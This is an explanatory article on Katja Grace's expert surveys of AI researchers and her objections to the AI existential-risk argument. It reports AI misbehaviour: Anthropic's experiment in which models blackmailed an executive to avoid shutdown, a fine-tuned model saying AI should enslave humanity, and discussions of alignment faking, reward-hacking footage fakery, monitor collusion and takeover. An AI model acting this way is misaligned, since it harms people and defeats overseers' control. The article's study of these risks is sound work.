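# Ben Yeoh's interview with Katja Grace on AI risk and expert surveys

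## The interview and the two people in it

Katja Grace is a co-founder of AI Impacts, a research group that surveys AI researchers about the future of their field and studies how AI might affect the world. Ben Yeoh, who interviewed her about AI risk and expert surveys, hosts *Ben Yeoh Chats*, a long-form interview podcast whose subjects range from climate science to the history of tattoos. A search of Yeoh's site and the show's listings found no recording or transcript of the interview, so the views described below come from what the two have published or said elsewhere. The interview is easy to confuse with a 39-minute podcast from 2026 because both hosts are called Ben. The journalist Ben Bradford made that podcast, and Grace (2026) recommended it in *Understand why AI is a doom-risk in 39 captivating minutes* as a version of her own case.

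An existential risk is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A war that killed a tenth of the world's population would be a catastrophe, but probably not an existential one, because the survivors could rebuild. Discussion of existential risk from AI is mostly about misaligned goals, meaning goals of an AI system that conflict with what people want. This conflict can arise without anyone intending it, because developers shape a system by training it on examples and scores, and a system can score well while pursuing something slightly different from what its developers had in mind.

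That is a nuisance when the system is weak. Grace explained why she thought it could be much worse in *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, an interview with another host from around the time of her 2022 survey. She expected new and alien kinds of mind to arrive together with an enormous increase in the amount of thinking that gets done, so that "huge piles of cognitive labor go to these new minds". She saw the giant risk in that combination.

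### Katja Grace and AI Impacts

Grace leads AI Impacts' research team. In a profile for TIME, Pillay (2024) credited her with giving the public some sense of how AI researchers think about the future, chiefly through a survey of more than 2,700 people who had recently published at leading AI venues. The survey, released in January 2024, was the largest of its kind. TIME put her on its list of 100 people in AI that year, and she also lists a place in Vox's Future Perfect 50 for 2023 among her honours.

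When Filan (2021) introduced Grace on his podcast, in *AI's Future and Impacts with Katja Grace*, he named two strands of work besides the surveys: collecting data on how rapidly AI tends to progress, and looking for weak points in the arguments that AI could be catastrophic. Grace is not a sceptic about the risk, though. In her 2026 post she wrote that she had long wanted more good short accounts of why AI poses an existential risk, and had kept putting off writing one herself. The reading list for *Katja Grace on Slowing Down AI*, an episode of another podcast, Hear This Idea, reflects both her scrutiny of the arguments and her concern about the risk. It includes an essay of counterarguments to the basic case for existential risk, and another that makes the case for thinking about slowing AI down.

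Grace, who runs the best-known surveys of AI researchers, has a public view on the question they are most often cited for. It is fair to keep that in mind when reading the surveys, but it is hardly a reason to dismiss them. In December 2024, AI Impacts published Ben Weinstein-Raun's reanalysis of its 2023 survey, along with the code, and in October 2025 Grace published answers to common questions about the method. Outsiders can use the code to check the calculations, but not to find out whether the wording of a question pushed people towards an answer, or whether the researchers who replied were more worried than those who didn't.

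The group has also done work other than surveys. In 2024 it ran an essay competition on the automation of wisdom and philosophy, with $25,000 in prizes, and Grace and Nathan Young published a collection of ten arguments that AI is an existential risk.

### Ben Yeoh and his show

Yeoh comes to AI as a generalist. His site has sections on investing, theatre and grants, and he has mentioned doing some work in climate and health. He describes his guests on *Ben Yeoh Chats* as scientists, economists, investors, theatre-makers, philosophers and others whose work interests him. The show began in April 2021, and Pod Engine listed 93 episodes by late October 2026. Yeoh has also been a bystander to several disasters. His notes for an episode with Lucy Easthope, who plans for and advises on disasters, mention the tsunami in Thailand, 9/11, the 7 July bombings in London, the Grenfell Tower fire and a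 mortar attack.

Yeoh's interviews usually last about an hour. They start with the guest's field and often move on to how the guest writes or works. Towards the end, he usually plays a quick game, naming things for the guest to call overrated or underrated, and then asks about current projects and advice for listeners.

AI risk has come up on the show since its first year. In 2021 Yeoh talked to Leopold Aschenbrenner, who later wrote the widely read *Situational Awareness*, about AI, existential risk, economic growth and falling fertility. A 2025 conversation about optimism with the writer Sumit Paul-Choudhury included a part on existential risks, according to Yeoh's summary. Yeoh explained his own thinking at more length in *Alex Petropoulos* (2026), an October episode with one of the people behind *Europe 2031*, a fictional scenario about Europe and advanced AI.

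There Yeoh divided catastrophic AI risk into two kinds. In the first, people create an intelligence far beyond their own and lose control of it. Humanity then disappears without understanding why, like mice that nobody much cares about. Many people he knows find this quite like science fiction, he said. In the second, AI stays a tool, but it gives people who want to do harm far greater capabilities at far lower cost, for instance to make a pandemic. He thought almost everyone found that more convincing. Petropoulos took both seriously. He thought it would be foolish to ignore loss of control, though he could see technical routes to a good outcome, and he said misuse would multiply dangers that people already worried about.

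Grace's "new minds" belong to the first version, which Yeoh's acquaintances find hard to believe. Yeoh himself is fairly optimistic, mainly for a reason that concerns the second. He argued that terrifying capabilities have existed for a long time, and that evil people could have done much more damage over the past 10 or 20 years than they did. The reasons they didn't are complicated, but he thinks they should still hold.

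I'd want to know which reasons.

More accessible tools change little if such people have lacked the will to cause harm, but if they have lacked the skill, AI that supplies expert help on request removes what kept everyone safe. The argument also doesn't apply to loss of control, where the harm doesn't depend on anyone wanting it.

Yeoh also drew some comfort from progress on climate change. He said the median scenario ten or twenty years ago was perhaps four degrees of warming and is now between two and three, so people can act on a slow and complicated problem and prevent some of the worst outcomes. He admitted that the comparison is inexact because AI carries a tail risk, a small chance of an extreme result. How much weight to give that chance is a question of expected value, which means multiplying how good or bad each outcome would be by its probability. In the overrated/underrated round,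 Yeoh said that people who think in expected values do it far too much and that everyone else should do it a little more.

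## What surveys of AI researchers have found since 2016

Expected-value reasoning requires probabilities, and the most quoted ones for AI come from the surveys Grace has led. She ran the first in 2016, repeated it in 2022 and 2023 with almost the same questions, and ran a fourth in 2024. In October 2025 she wrote that the fourth survey's results were coming soon, but the AI Impacts blog had posted nothing since then as of mid-April 2026, so the 2023 survey is the latest with published results.

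*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reported a survey of researchers who had published in 2015 at two leading machine-learning conferences, NIPS (now NeurIPS) and ICML. AI Impacts wrote to a random share of the researchers who had published at the same two conferences in 2021 for its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022). *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reported the 2023 survey, which widened the pool to six publication venues.

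The survey results depend mostly on two definitions. High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) arrives when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when, for any occupation, people could build machines that do it better and more cheaply than human workers. In the 2023 survey, Grace's team told respondents to ignore work where being human is an advantage in itself, such as sitting on a jury, and to consider what is feasible rather than what people would adopt.

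| Survey | Researchers contacted | Replies | Even odds of HLMI by | Even odds of FAOL by | Median chance of an extremely bad outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,634 | 352 (21%) | 2061 | 2138 | 5% |
| 2022 | about 4,271 | 738 (17%) | 2060 | 2164 | 5% |
| 2023 | about 20,000 | 2,778 (15%) | 2047 | 2116 | 5% |

AI Impacts first published the 2022 survey's date for HLMI as 2059, and small changes to the code later moved it to 2060. The expected date barely changed in six years, then moved 13 years earlier in the fourteen months that included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Surveying researchers from more venues doesn't seem to explain the jump, since Grace's team found that it had no notable effect on opinion. Forecasts for narrower tasks moved much less. Of the 32 tasks in both the 2022 and 2023 surveys, 21 moved earlier and 11 later, and the average shift was one year.

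Forecasts also differed by where respondents had studied. In 2016, those with an undergraduate degree from Asia expected HLMI in 30 years, while those with one from North America expected it in 74. In 2023, the Asian group expected it only 11 years earlier than all other respondents.

### From single answers to one forecast

Each respondent in these surveys gives three pairs of a year and a probability for HLMI, rather than a single year. The analysts fit a smooth curve to the three points using a gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero today, climb towards 100%, and can have a long tail of late dates. Each curve is defined by a shape *k* and a scale *θ* (in years). The analysts then average everyone's curves, year by year, and find the year in which the average reaches 50%.

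Here are two respondents, Mira and Tom, both invented. Mira gives HLMI a 10% chance within 3 years, 50% within 10 and 90% within 23. Tom gives it 5% within 10 years, 15% within 20 and 50% within 50. A gamma curve with shape 2 comes within a percentage point of all six answers if the scale is 6 years for Mira and 30 for Tom. With that shape, the chance that HLMI has arrived by year *t* is

1 − (1 + *t*/*θ*) × e^(−*t*/*θ*)

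which gives the following figures:

| Years from now | Mira (invented) | Tom (invented) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 20% | 1% | 11% |
| 10 | 50% | 4% | 27% |
| 20 | 85% | 14% | 49% |
| 50 | nearly 100% | 50% | 75% |

The average crosses 50% just after year 20, earlier than the halfway point of 30 years between Mira's midpoint of 10 and Tom's of 50. It crosses 10% just before year 5, when Tom still gives HLMI about a 1% chance, so the early end of the joint forecast comes almost entirely from Mira's forecast.

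The average forecast in the 2023 survey was a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027. This may not reflect what a typical researcher believes, because the average can reach 10% if a minority expects HLMI very soon while most give it almost no chance by then.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) points out that both the fitting and the averaging require judgement calls. Even for Mira and Tom, averaging curves instead of midpoints changes the result by ten years. Ben Weinstein-Raun announced this reanalysis on the AI Impacts blog in December 2024.

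### How the wording moves the dates

The forecasts of dates show two large framing effects, which are changes in answers caused by how a question is worded rather than what it asks.

Half the respondents get fixed probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and supply the years, as Mira did. The other half get fixed years, usually 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, and supply the probabilities, as Tom did. In 2023, the people who supplied years put even odds of HLMI 17 years away, and the people who supplied probabilities put them 34 years away, although the format logically shouldn't matter because both groups were describing points on the same kind of curve. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they weight the two equally. The published date of 2047 is therefore a compromise between roughly 2040 and 2057.

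Asking about occupations instead of tasks had a far bigger effect. Respondents asked about occupations gave even odds that machines could do all of them by 2116, about 70 years later than the date for HLMI, and the gap was more than 60 years in all three surveys. If machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation would be left. Grace and colleagues found a similar oddity in the 2016 answers about respondents' own job. The group educated in Asia expected HLMI in 30 years but the automation of AI research in 109.

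There are possible explanations besides inconsistency. Only the HLMI question included an instruction to assume that science continues without major disruption. Before the FAOL question, respondents considered truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, then named a job that would be among the last to be automated, which may have made them think of the difficulties. Some may have pictured physical work only when they read "occupation", or may have answered about adoption despite being told not to. Grace's team doesn't know which of these, if any, is responsible.

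Quoting 2047 without 2116 would therefore be a mistake, as would treating either as the date researchers believe in. The changes over time are more informative than the dates. The wording of the questions stayed nearly constant, so it can't explain why both forecasts moved earlier between 2022 and 2023. Even the question format that produced later forecasts yielded 34 years in 2023, compared with 37 years for both formats combined in 2022.

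### The chance of an extremely bad outcome

For this question, respondents assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". According to *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the mean answers, from best outcome to worst, were 23%, 29%, 21%, 18% and 9%. The median for the worst outcome was 5%, as in 2016 and 2022.

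The median is the answer of the person in the middle, and the mean is higher because a minority gave much larger numbers. In 2022, a quarter of respondents put the chance of the worst outcome at zero. In 2023, 38% gave it at least a 10% chance, and one in ten gave it at least 25%. About 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of those still gave at least a 5% chance to something like extinction.

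"Extremely bad" is vague, so Grace's team also asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Each respondent in 2023 saw one of three versions:

| Version of the question | Respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances cause it | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes it | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
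| Future AI advances cause it within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |

The answers in the middle row are inconsistent, because losing control of AI is only one way for AI advances to end in extinction or disempowerment, so it can't be more likely than all the ways together. When the same thing happened in 2022, AI Impacts suggested it might be noise, since different people had answered each version. It also suggested the representativeness heuristic, the habit of judging a detailed story more probable because it sounds more typical. Noise is a weaker explanation for the 2023 result, because the samples were several times larger and the difference between the two means is about 2.7 times its standard error, which would seldom happen by chance.

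I don't think the fall in the mean chance of an extremely bad outcome, from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, is good evidence that researchers had become less worried. In the same table, the mean answer to the first extinction question rose slightly, from 15.7% to 16.2%.

Opinion on safety research has moved more clearly. The share of respondents who wanted society to give it higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 69% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. In the 2023 survey, Grace's team also showed people a summary of the computer scientist Stuart Russell's argument that advanced AI would deliver exactly what people ask for instead of what they want. About 54% called this a very important problem or one of the most important in the field. Most also thought it was harder than other problems in AI, but they didn't generally think it was more valuable to work on today.

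### The objections and Grace's replies

Most of the people Grace's team wrote to never answered. This could have skewed the results if those who answered differed from those who didn't, a problem called non-response bias. The worry is that researchers who fear AI are keener to fill in a survey about its future. Grace responded to this and other complaints in the FAQ that AI Impacts published in October 2025.

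Grace pointed out that the 2023 invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and that the team offered respondents about $50 each to attract people with no special interest in it. About 95% of those who answered any question reached the end, so few can have quit over the questions about extinction. She calculated that even if the missing people had been the least worried ones, the median would still have been 5%. Some of the bias she could measure would have lowered the risk estimates, because people who had studied in Asia were less likely than average to reply, and those who did reply expected HLMI sooner and gave higher risks.

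In her strongest check, she looked only at respondents who said they had given little or very little thought to the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. Concern about extinction is very unlikely to have drawn them to the survey, and their median was also 5%.

That addresses the concern that worried researchers were more eager to respond, but it is less informative about sceptics who deleted the invitation because they think the subject is silly. Grace knows of a few people who declined because of their opinions. In 2024 she gave non-respondents a link to explain why they hadn't taken part, and two of the twelve who used it mentioned such motives. Twelve people out of tens of thousands are too few to show how common this is. Still, 38% of the 2,704 people who answered the question about outcomes in 2023, or roughly a thousand published AI researchers, gave an extremely bad outcome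 at least a 10% chance. That count would be the same even if every non-respondent would have answered zero.

Another complaint is that people who write 5% may mean something much smaller. In an experiment by Karger and colleagues (2023), college graduates gave extinction probabilities almost a million times lower when they first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of death by lightning, and answered in the form "1 in X". Grace replied that someone who means 0.0001% and feels obliged to type a whole number would type 0 or 1, not 5. She also noted that researchers who have thought a lot about the subject give numbers similar to or somewhat higher than other researchers' numbers, although they have presumably seen examples of small risks.

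Grace's first point addresses careless typing, but it works less well against the possibility that people have no stable number in mind and take one from the examples and the format. She said that, as far as she knew, the effect had been seen only once, and that nobody had shown the lower answers to be better. Both points are fair, but the size of the effect among AI researchers will remain unknown until someone tries the experiment on them.

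Grace concedes that AI researchers' predictions differ so widely that most of them must be wrong, and that the predictions change with the wording of the questions. She also accepts that "extremely bad" may cover many outcomes short of literal extinction. She argues for surveying researchers anyway because people used to say nobody working in AI was worried about it, which the surveys disprove, and because every policy on AI rests on somebody's guess about the future. The first argument holds as long as the researchers answered honestly, even if their forecasts are wrong. The second holds only if their guesses are better than the alternatives, which the surveys can't establish by themselves.

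The work has at least been peer reviewed. The *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* published the 2016 survey, and Grace, Sandkühler, Stewart and their co-authors later published the 2023 survey there.

### Other polls

In an earlier follow-up, in 2019, Zhang and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers a similar but not identical question and found a median probability of 2% for an extremely bad outcome, instead of 5%. The small change in wording might explain the difference.

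The University College London survey by O'Donovan and colleagues (2025) was about 50% larger than Grace's 2023 survey. Grace says its response rate was 4%, compared with 15% for hers, and that it apparently left out a fifth of the completed questionnaires. She is comparing a rival survey with her own, but a larger sample doesn't make up for a lower response rate if the people who reply differ from those who don't.

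The Forecasting Research Institute instead asks a panel of experts about specific developments, such as the share of working hours in which AI will help. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the great majority of forecasts fell far short of the imminent superintelligence that the heads of AI labs had been warning about. About half of the variation in the answers came from disagreement between experts, and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. An averaged curve like Mira and Tom's blends the two, so a wide spread in Grace's forecasts doesn't show by itself how much her respondents disagree.

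### The forecasts against events

Some of the forecasts can now be checked against events. In 2016, researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could write high-school essays by 2026, and ChatGPT was doing so within months of its launch in late 2022. In 2023, they gave at least a 50% chance that by 2028 AI could build a payment-processing site from scratch, and at least a 50% chance that it could download and fine-tune a language model on its own. By late 2026, AI agents often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more, so those dates look too late, if anything.

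Of the 39 tasks in the 2023 survey, researchers expected two in mathematics to take AI the longest. They expected AI to prove theorems fit for top journals in 22 years and to solve a long-standing problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in 27 years, or by about 2050. Two years after the survey, the median expert in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. That is a better than even chance about ten years earlier than the survey's estimate, but the question was easier because substantial help also counted.

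The researchers in Grace's survey expected AI to be able to wire a new house ten years before it could solve a problem of that kind. Her team also asked which existing occupation would be among the last that machines could take over. The most common kind of answer, with 91 replies, was computer and mathematical work.

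## The argument that AI leads to catastrophe, and Grace's objections

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), Grace (2022) set out, step by step, the usual argument for how AI would lead to catastrophe, mainly to list the gaps she saw in it. She reconstructed the argument from many conversations with people who worry about AI, and she thought someone could probably fill some of the gaps.

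The argument is about superhuman AI, which in her essay means systems somewhat more capable than the most capable person. It has three steps:

1. Any such system is likely to be goal-directed, meaning that it chooses its actions because they bring about some outcome.
2. The outcomes these systems want will probably be about as bad, by human standards, as an empty universe.
3. If most of them have bad goals, the future will very likely be bad, because together they could take control of it from people.

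Companies have a reason to build goal-directed systems, because a system that accepts an objective is worth more than one that needs a person to break the objective into tasks. Training may also produce such systems by accident. A system with conflicting preferences also has some reason to make them consistent, which could make it more goal-directed over time.

The case for expecting bad goals is that nobody knows how to specify what people want, or how to give a machine any particular goal reliably. Harmful goals are easier to find than good ones and may be useful for a while. For example, an AI whose only goal was to maximise a company's revenue might serve the company well until it had enough influence to raise revenue at everyone else's expense.

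Goals can also conflict without looking opposed. Grace imagines one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Red cubes would satisfy both, but both projects need energy, and if there isn't enough for both, the two people will compete for it. Many ambitious goals give an AI system a similar reason to seize resources that people need.

The loss of control could be quick, if AI systems improved themselves in a runaway cycle or invented something very destructive. It could also be slow, as they gathered money and influence.

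### How single-minded AI systems would be

Grace's first objection concerns the word "goal-directed". The argument only works if AI systems behave roughly like utility maximisers, which always take the action they expect to score best on a fixed ranking of outcomes. A thermostat pushes a room towards 68 degrees, but only by switching the heating on and off. Something much closer to a utility maximiser would look for every worthwhile way to reach that temperature. Grace says it would upgrade the house, buy research, influence the owner's culture and build a vast mining empire.

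No real system can maximise perfectly, because the calculations are intractable. Everything from thermostats to people falls short to some degree, and Grace suspects that many useful systems could fall far short. Her example is a household robot that runs on a huge number of rules such as "if the body is in the hallway, move north". With enough rules, it could tidy a house reliably. It wouldn't look for strange new ways to do so, and nothing in it would push it to become more single-minded.

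She also doubts that market forces would push AI systems to become utility maximisers. If utility maximisers tend to wreck things their owners care about, customers have a reason to buy tamer systems, much as employers often prefer staff who follow the rules to staff who advance the company in unforeseen ways. A system that tries to make its own preferences consistent might also fail. For example, it might prefer apples to bananas, like bananas and oranges equally, prefer oranges to pears, and prefer pears to apples. If it notices a problem with oranges and pears and decides to value them equally, its preferences are still circular.

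Critics of the essay replied that an AI's inner workings matter less than the difficulty of its task. An AI can drive a car across town without doing anything novel. But if people ask for something humanity has failed to achieve, such as preventing every disease, a system that reliably delivers it must find new methods, many of which involve acquiring resources or manipulating people. Competition also makes tasks harder. For example, an election is harder to win when the other party has an equally good AI.

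This reply works against the example of the tidying robot, which is reassuring only if people never want anything harder done. But it doesn't show that hard tasks generally lead to harmful methods. A system could find a proof that had escaped mathematicians for a century by trying unusual lemmas, without acquiring anything or deceiving anyone. The danger is greater for tasks that depend on other people's behaviour, where manipulation is one way to succeed.

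The market has also moved away from one of the safer futures in Grace's essay. In that future, people mostly wanted systems like the 2022 versions of GPT and the image generator DALL-E, which turned an input into an output without pursuing a goal. Developers have since built agents that work towards an objective over many steps. This supports the prediction that people would want goal-directed systems, though an agent that finishes a software project is still far from one that builds a mining empire.

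*Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025), an experiment at the AI developer Anthropic, tested such agents by giving 16 models from several developers control of a fictional company's email. In one scenario, the model read that an executive was having an affair and planned to shut the model down that afternoon. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 blackmailed him in 96% of runs, and several competitors' models did so in about 80% or more.

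No one had told the models to protect themselves at any cost, and none of them was a utility maximiser. The result is therefore evidence against the idea that an AI is safe as long as it isn't a perfect maximiser. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use, because the researchers deliberately left the models few harmless ways to avoid being replaced. The researchers also knew of no such behaviour outside experiments at the time.

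### Whether AI values could be close enough

If AI systems do pursue goals seriously, Grace asks how far those goals would be from human ones. People disagree with each other even after long reflection, so human values cover a range. Letting an AI with values in that range decide the long-run future would be no worse, on average, than letting other people decide it. So AI won't necessarily be a disaster even if nobody can align it perfectly.

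She expects the gap to be small if AI systems learn values from examples, as people partly do, and notes that more data would shrink it. She makes a large exception for a system that understood it was in training and pretended to share its developers' goals until it was free to act on its own, because its real goals could be almost anything.

Her best-known example compares human values to faces. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on AI risk, had argued that human value is fragile because if a designer leaves out just one part of it, such as boredom, the best possible future might be the same perfect moment repeated for ever. Grace answered that faces are fragile in the same sense, since a face without a nose looks badly wrong, but image generators that learn from photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. A child drawing from memory might leave it out, just as a person listing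 human values might leave out boredom, but machine learning doesn't work from that kind of list.

Whether this is reassuring depends on what a small error is. Let *U* be how good an outcome really is and *V* the score that an AI has learned to give it. If the two never differ by more than some amount *ε*, the outcome the AI likes best can't be much worse than the best one available:

*U*(AI's choice) ≥ *V*(AI's choice) − *ε* ≥ *V*(best outcome) − *ε* ≥ *U*(best outcome) − 2*ε*

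The middle step holds because the AI chose the outcome with the highest *V*. On a scale of 0 to 100, errors of up to 3 points could make that outcome at most 6 points worse than the best one. Grace has this situation in mind, and she is right about it.

Her critics were worried about a score that is accurate almost everywhere and badly wrong in a few places. Imagine an AI that guards a vault and learned its job from people who rated camera footage. The figures are invented:

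| Outcome | Real value | Learned score |
|---|---|---|
| The vault is safe | 90 | 88 |
| Thieves get in but the AI catches them | 70 | 71 |
| Thieves empty the vault and the AI fakes the footage | 0 | 95 |

If the AI scored another 997 outcomes perfectly, its average error would be less than a tenth of a point. But it would still choose the fake footage, because an AI that searches for the highest score tends to pick outcomes whose scores are too high. More examples of the same kind wouldn't help, since the raters can't tell real footage from fake.

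Grace's face comparison holds for systems that mostly imitate people, but the critics' reply succeeds for systems that search hard for a high score. An image generator produces faces like the ones it has seen. If someone instead searches for the picture that a face-recognition program rates as most face-like, the result often doesn't look like a face at all. Chatbots and agents combine imitation and search, because developers first train them to imitate human writing and then train them further on scores.

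One experiment offers some evidence on how training shapes values in such a mixture. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding examples in which the assistant inserted security flaws without telling the user. On a selected set of questions unrelated to code, the trained model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including the opinion that AI should enslave humanity, while the original model never did.

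That counts against the view that small mistakes in training lead to small differences in values. But the researchers also ran a version where the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class, and the hostile answers disappeared. The model seems to have learned what the examples implied about the assistant's intentions, rather than a random goal. This partly supports Grace, since it suggests that models learn broad ideas of good and bad conduct from human writing. But developers can apparently move a model from good conduct to bad by accident.

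Grace also points out that a system needs long-term goals to have much reason to take over. Someone who cares only about winning a timed game of chess shouldn't spend the time raising money for better chess research. The critics answered that goals that extend a few years ahead would be enough if a takeover needed only a year. That is correct, but it assumes an AI system could take over that quickly, which Grace disputes next.

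### Whether intelligence brings power

People often introduce AI risk by saying that humans rule over other animals because humans are smarter, so something even smarter would rule over humans. Grace thinks this mistakes the source of human power. She compares Alice, a Stone Age genius, with Bob, an ordinary present-day American. Alice might spend her whole day fetching water, while Bob can order drinks from across the ocean because of what other people discovered, built and organised before him.

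An AI somewhat smarter than a person therefore shouldn't be expected to outdo a whole society. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, took about a hundred thousand people several years, even with the brilliant mathematician John von Neumann working on it.

Grace also argues that intelligence doesn't reliably outweigh other advantages. Elephants don't rule gnats, Mensa isn't a major force in the world, and people with an IQ of 130 earn only about $6,000 to $18,500 a year more than average. AI systems may start without money, legal rights or trust, and the wages for their work may go to their owners. Most goals are also easier to achieve without world domination. For example, Grace says that taking over the universe might help her a little in finding a good romance, but it would take an absurd amount of effort.

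These points are strong objections to the idea that one system slightly cleverer than any person could suddenly take over. But developers won't stop at that level. Her critics argued that as long as people want harder things done, they will keep building more capable systems, and eventually some of those systems will be able to overpower humanity. Grace accepts much of this. She thinks AI systems with the combined ability of a million human civilisations probably could take over, and that AI may well be better than people at absorbing existing knowledge and at coordinating.

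However, the capability needed for a takeover also rises over time. People may learn to control AI better, and they can use some AI systems to watch others. Weapons have made individual soldiers far more powerful over the centuries, but no lone soldier can conquer a country, because the other soldiers have the same weapons. For AI, this defence works only if the systems keeping watch don't side with the ones they monitor. Copies of one model might do so more readily than soldiers would, because they have more in common, but secret cooperation is difficult for anyone.

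Even if AI systems never plotted against them, people could lose control gradually. They might legally own every company but find it harder each year to get what they wanted from the economy, perhaps without noticing. If Grace's objections are right, this would happen more slowly, but it could still happen. She sketches a world where her points about human power hold, and even there, AI systems might take power in the long run if nothing else changed.

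Speed matters because a slow change gives people time to correct mistakes. The usual reason to expect a fast change is recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then builds even better AI. Grace replies that feedback loops can run at any speed, and that technology has long helped people improve technology without an explosion. Yeoh is doubtful too. On Yeoh's website, Then Do Better, he asked Petropoulos whether recursive self-improvement was overrated or underrated. Petropoulos called it overrated but possible, since people outside the labs can't see what the bottlenecks are. Yeoh thought a little of it was already happening and put it at "probably 5%".

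He didn't say what the 5% referred to, but if AI is already helping with some AI research, he presumably meant a runaway version of that. If he is right, that would rule out the quickest route to disaster but leave the gradual one open.

### The comparison with corporations

Grace also tests the whole argument by replacing "AI systems" with "corporations". Corporations pursue goals that differ from human welfare, and nobody can reliably give them exactly the goals society wants. They can do things far beyond any individual's abilities, and they seek power. By the same three steps, they should be on course to destroy everything of value, but most people think they cause serious, manageable problems.

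The obvious answer is that corporations consist of people, who have their own aims and can refuse orders. Getting thousands of them to work together is slow and difficult. Each corporation also employs only a small part of humanity, so it has no clear way to become more powerful than everyone else. AI systems might have none of these limits, because their owners can copy them and run them faster.

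This is a good reason to worry more about AI than about corporations, but anyone who gives it has to concede Grace's point. The three steps don't include copying, coordination or growth without limit, and the argument is incomplete without them. Once they are added, the history of corporations is less comforting. A corporation's staff are one of the restraints on it, and a corporation that replaced most of them with AI would lose much of that restraint.

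### Why Grace still takes the risk seriously

Despite these objections, Grace concluded in 2022 that existential risk from AI was "a reasonable concern", though she didn't see how anyone could come to think it overwhelmingly likely. These views are consistent because most of her objections are that a step in the argument might fail, not that it will. Whether AI values will be close enough to human ones and how much power extra intelligence brings are questions of degree, and nobody has measured either.

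The following year, Grace gave a talk at a conference for effective altruists, people who try to use evidence to do the most good. In *Will AI end everything?* (Grace, 2023), she tried to turn this kind of uncertainty into a numerical estimate by combining the arguments, the counterarguments and the replies to them. She called the exercise a guide to guessing.

A simple version of such an exercise multiplies the probabilities of the three steps, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones are true. Someone who gives every step 90% gets a 73% chance of catastrophe, and someone who gives every step 60% gets 22%. To get 5%, the median answer in Grace's surveys, a person would have to give each step only about 37%. These step probabilities are illustrations, not Grace's figures. Her objections can justify step probabilities well below 90%, but a person would need much more confidence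 in them to bring the total close to zero.

The multiplication leaves out other routes to disaster, such as people using AI to make a pandemic. It also tempts people to invent extra steps, because every added step lowers the answer, even if that step was never really in doubt.

By 2026 Grace was promoting the case for concern rather than her list of objections to it. She recommended an episode of Ben Bradford's *Are We Doomed?*, a weekly podcast that started in April, as a version of her own case. The episode also features Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, discussing what to do about the problem. Texas Public Radio's announcement of the series, *A new NPR Network podcast asks the big question* (2026), listed AI alongside nuclear war, asteroids and the Yellowstone supervolcano.

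This change of emphasis doesn't by itself mean that she now thinks catastrophe is more likely. She was already talking about a "giant risk" around the time she published her objections. Someone who put the chance at 10% throughout could have used both "reasonable concern" and "doom-risk", the term in the title of her 2026 post.

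## Whether AI progress should be slowed

Grace told Hear This Idea in 2023 that when she last worked through the numbers, she got about a 19% chance that AI would destroy the world. For years, most people in her circles who worried about AI tried to make it safe and hardly discussed slowing it down, though anyone who thought the risk was close to that high might be expected to want AI built more slowly.

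In an August 2022 post, also carried by the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2022), the blogger Scott Alexander imagined a world where oil companies and environmental activists formed one friendly "fossil fuel community" and went to the same parties. He wrote that AI was already like that, since two of the biggest safety teams worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, the two biggest developers. He said people who feared AI could instead act like real environmentalists, by glaring at friends who took jobs advancing AI or campaigning for burdensome rules.

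Alexander also gave reasons not to slow AI progress. A slowdown would mostly hold back the United States and the more careful companies, worldwide agreement looked very hard to reach, and AI researchers might come to see the safety community as enemies. When Grace first responded to him in an interview, he wrote that he wasn't sure she really disagreed with *Why Not Slow AI Progress?*.

Grace (2022) gave her full answer in December, in *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She had no strong view on whether anyone should slow AI, but she thought the first guess should be "probably". She objected most to the double standard of people who had spent over a decade trying to design a safe superhuman machine but dismissed a slowdown as too ambitious.

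### What slowing down would involve

Grace counts several things as slowing AI. Progress could slow in general, for example because funding fell. Researchers could move from very large, poorly understood models to less risky work. Developers could stop one kind of work until they had strong reasons to think it was safe, which for some systems might mean forever.

Grace suspected that people heard "slow down AI" and pictured either terrorism or a utopian world agreement. Most of the measures she listed are more ordinary. Labs could agree in advance on what would make them pause, governments could restrict the trade in computer chips, and companies could publish less of the research that helps their rivals. In the 1940s, the physicist Leo Szilard and his colleagues similarly delayed publishing nuclear research that might have helped Germany.

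Grace lists nuclear power, fracking, geoengineering and human cloning among the valuable technologies that people have held back for safety or ethical reasons. As far as she knew, countries had avoided genetically modifying humans even though they had no explicit agreement to do so, and China imprisoned a scientist who tried it on babies. She also thinks economic pressure is weaker than people assume. Alexander Fleming noticed in 1928 that a mould killed bacteria, but nobody made a serious effort to turn it into a drug until 1939, although bacterial illnesses were killing about 300,000 Americans a year.

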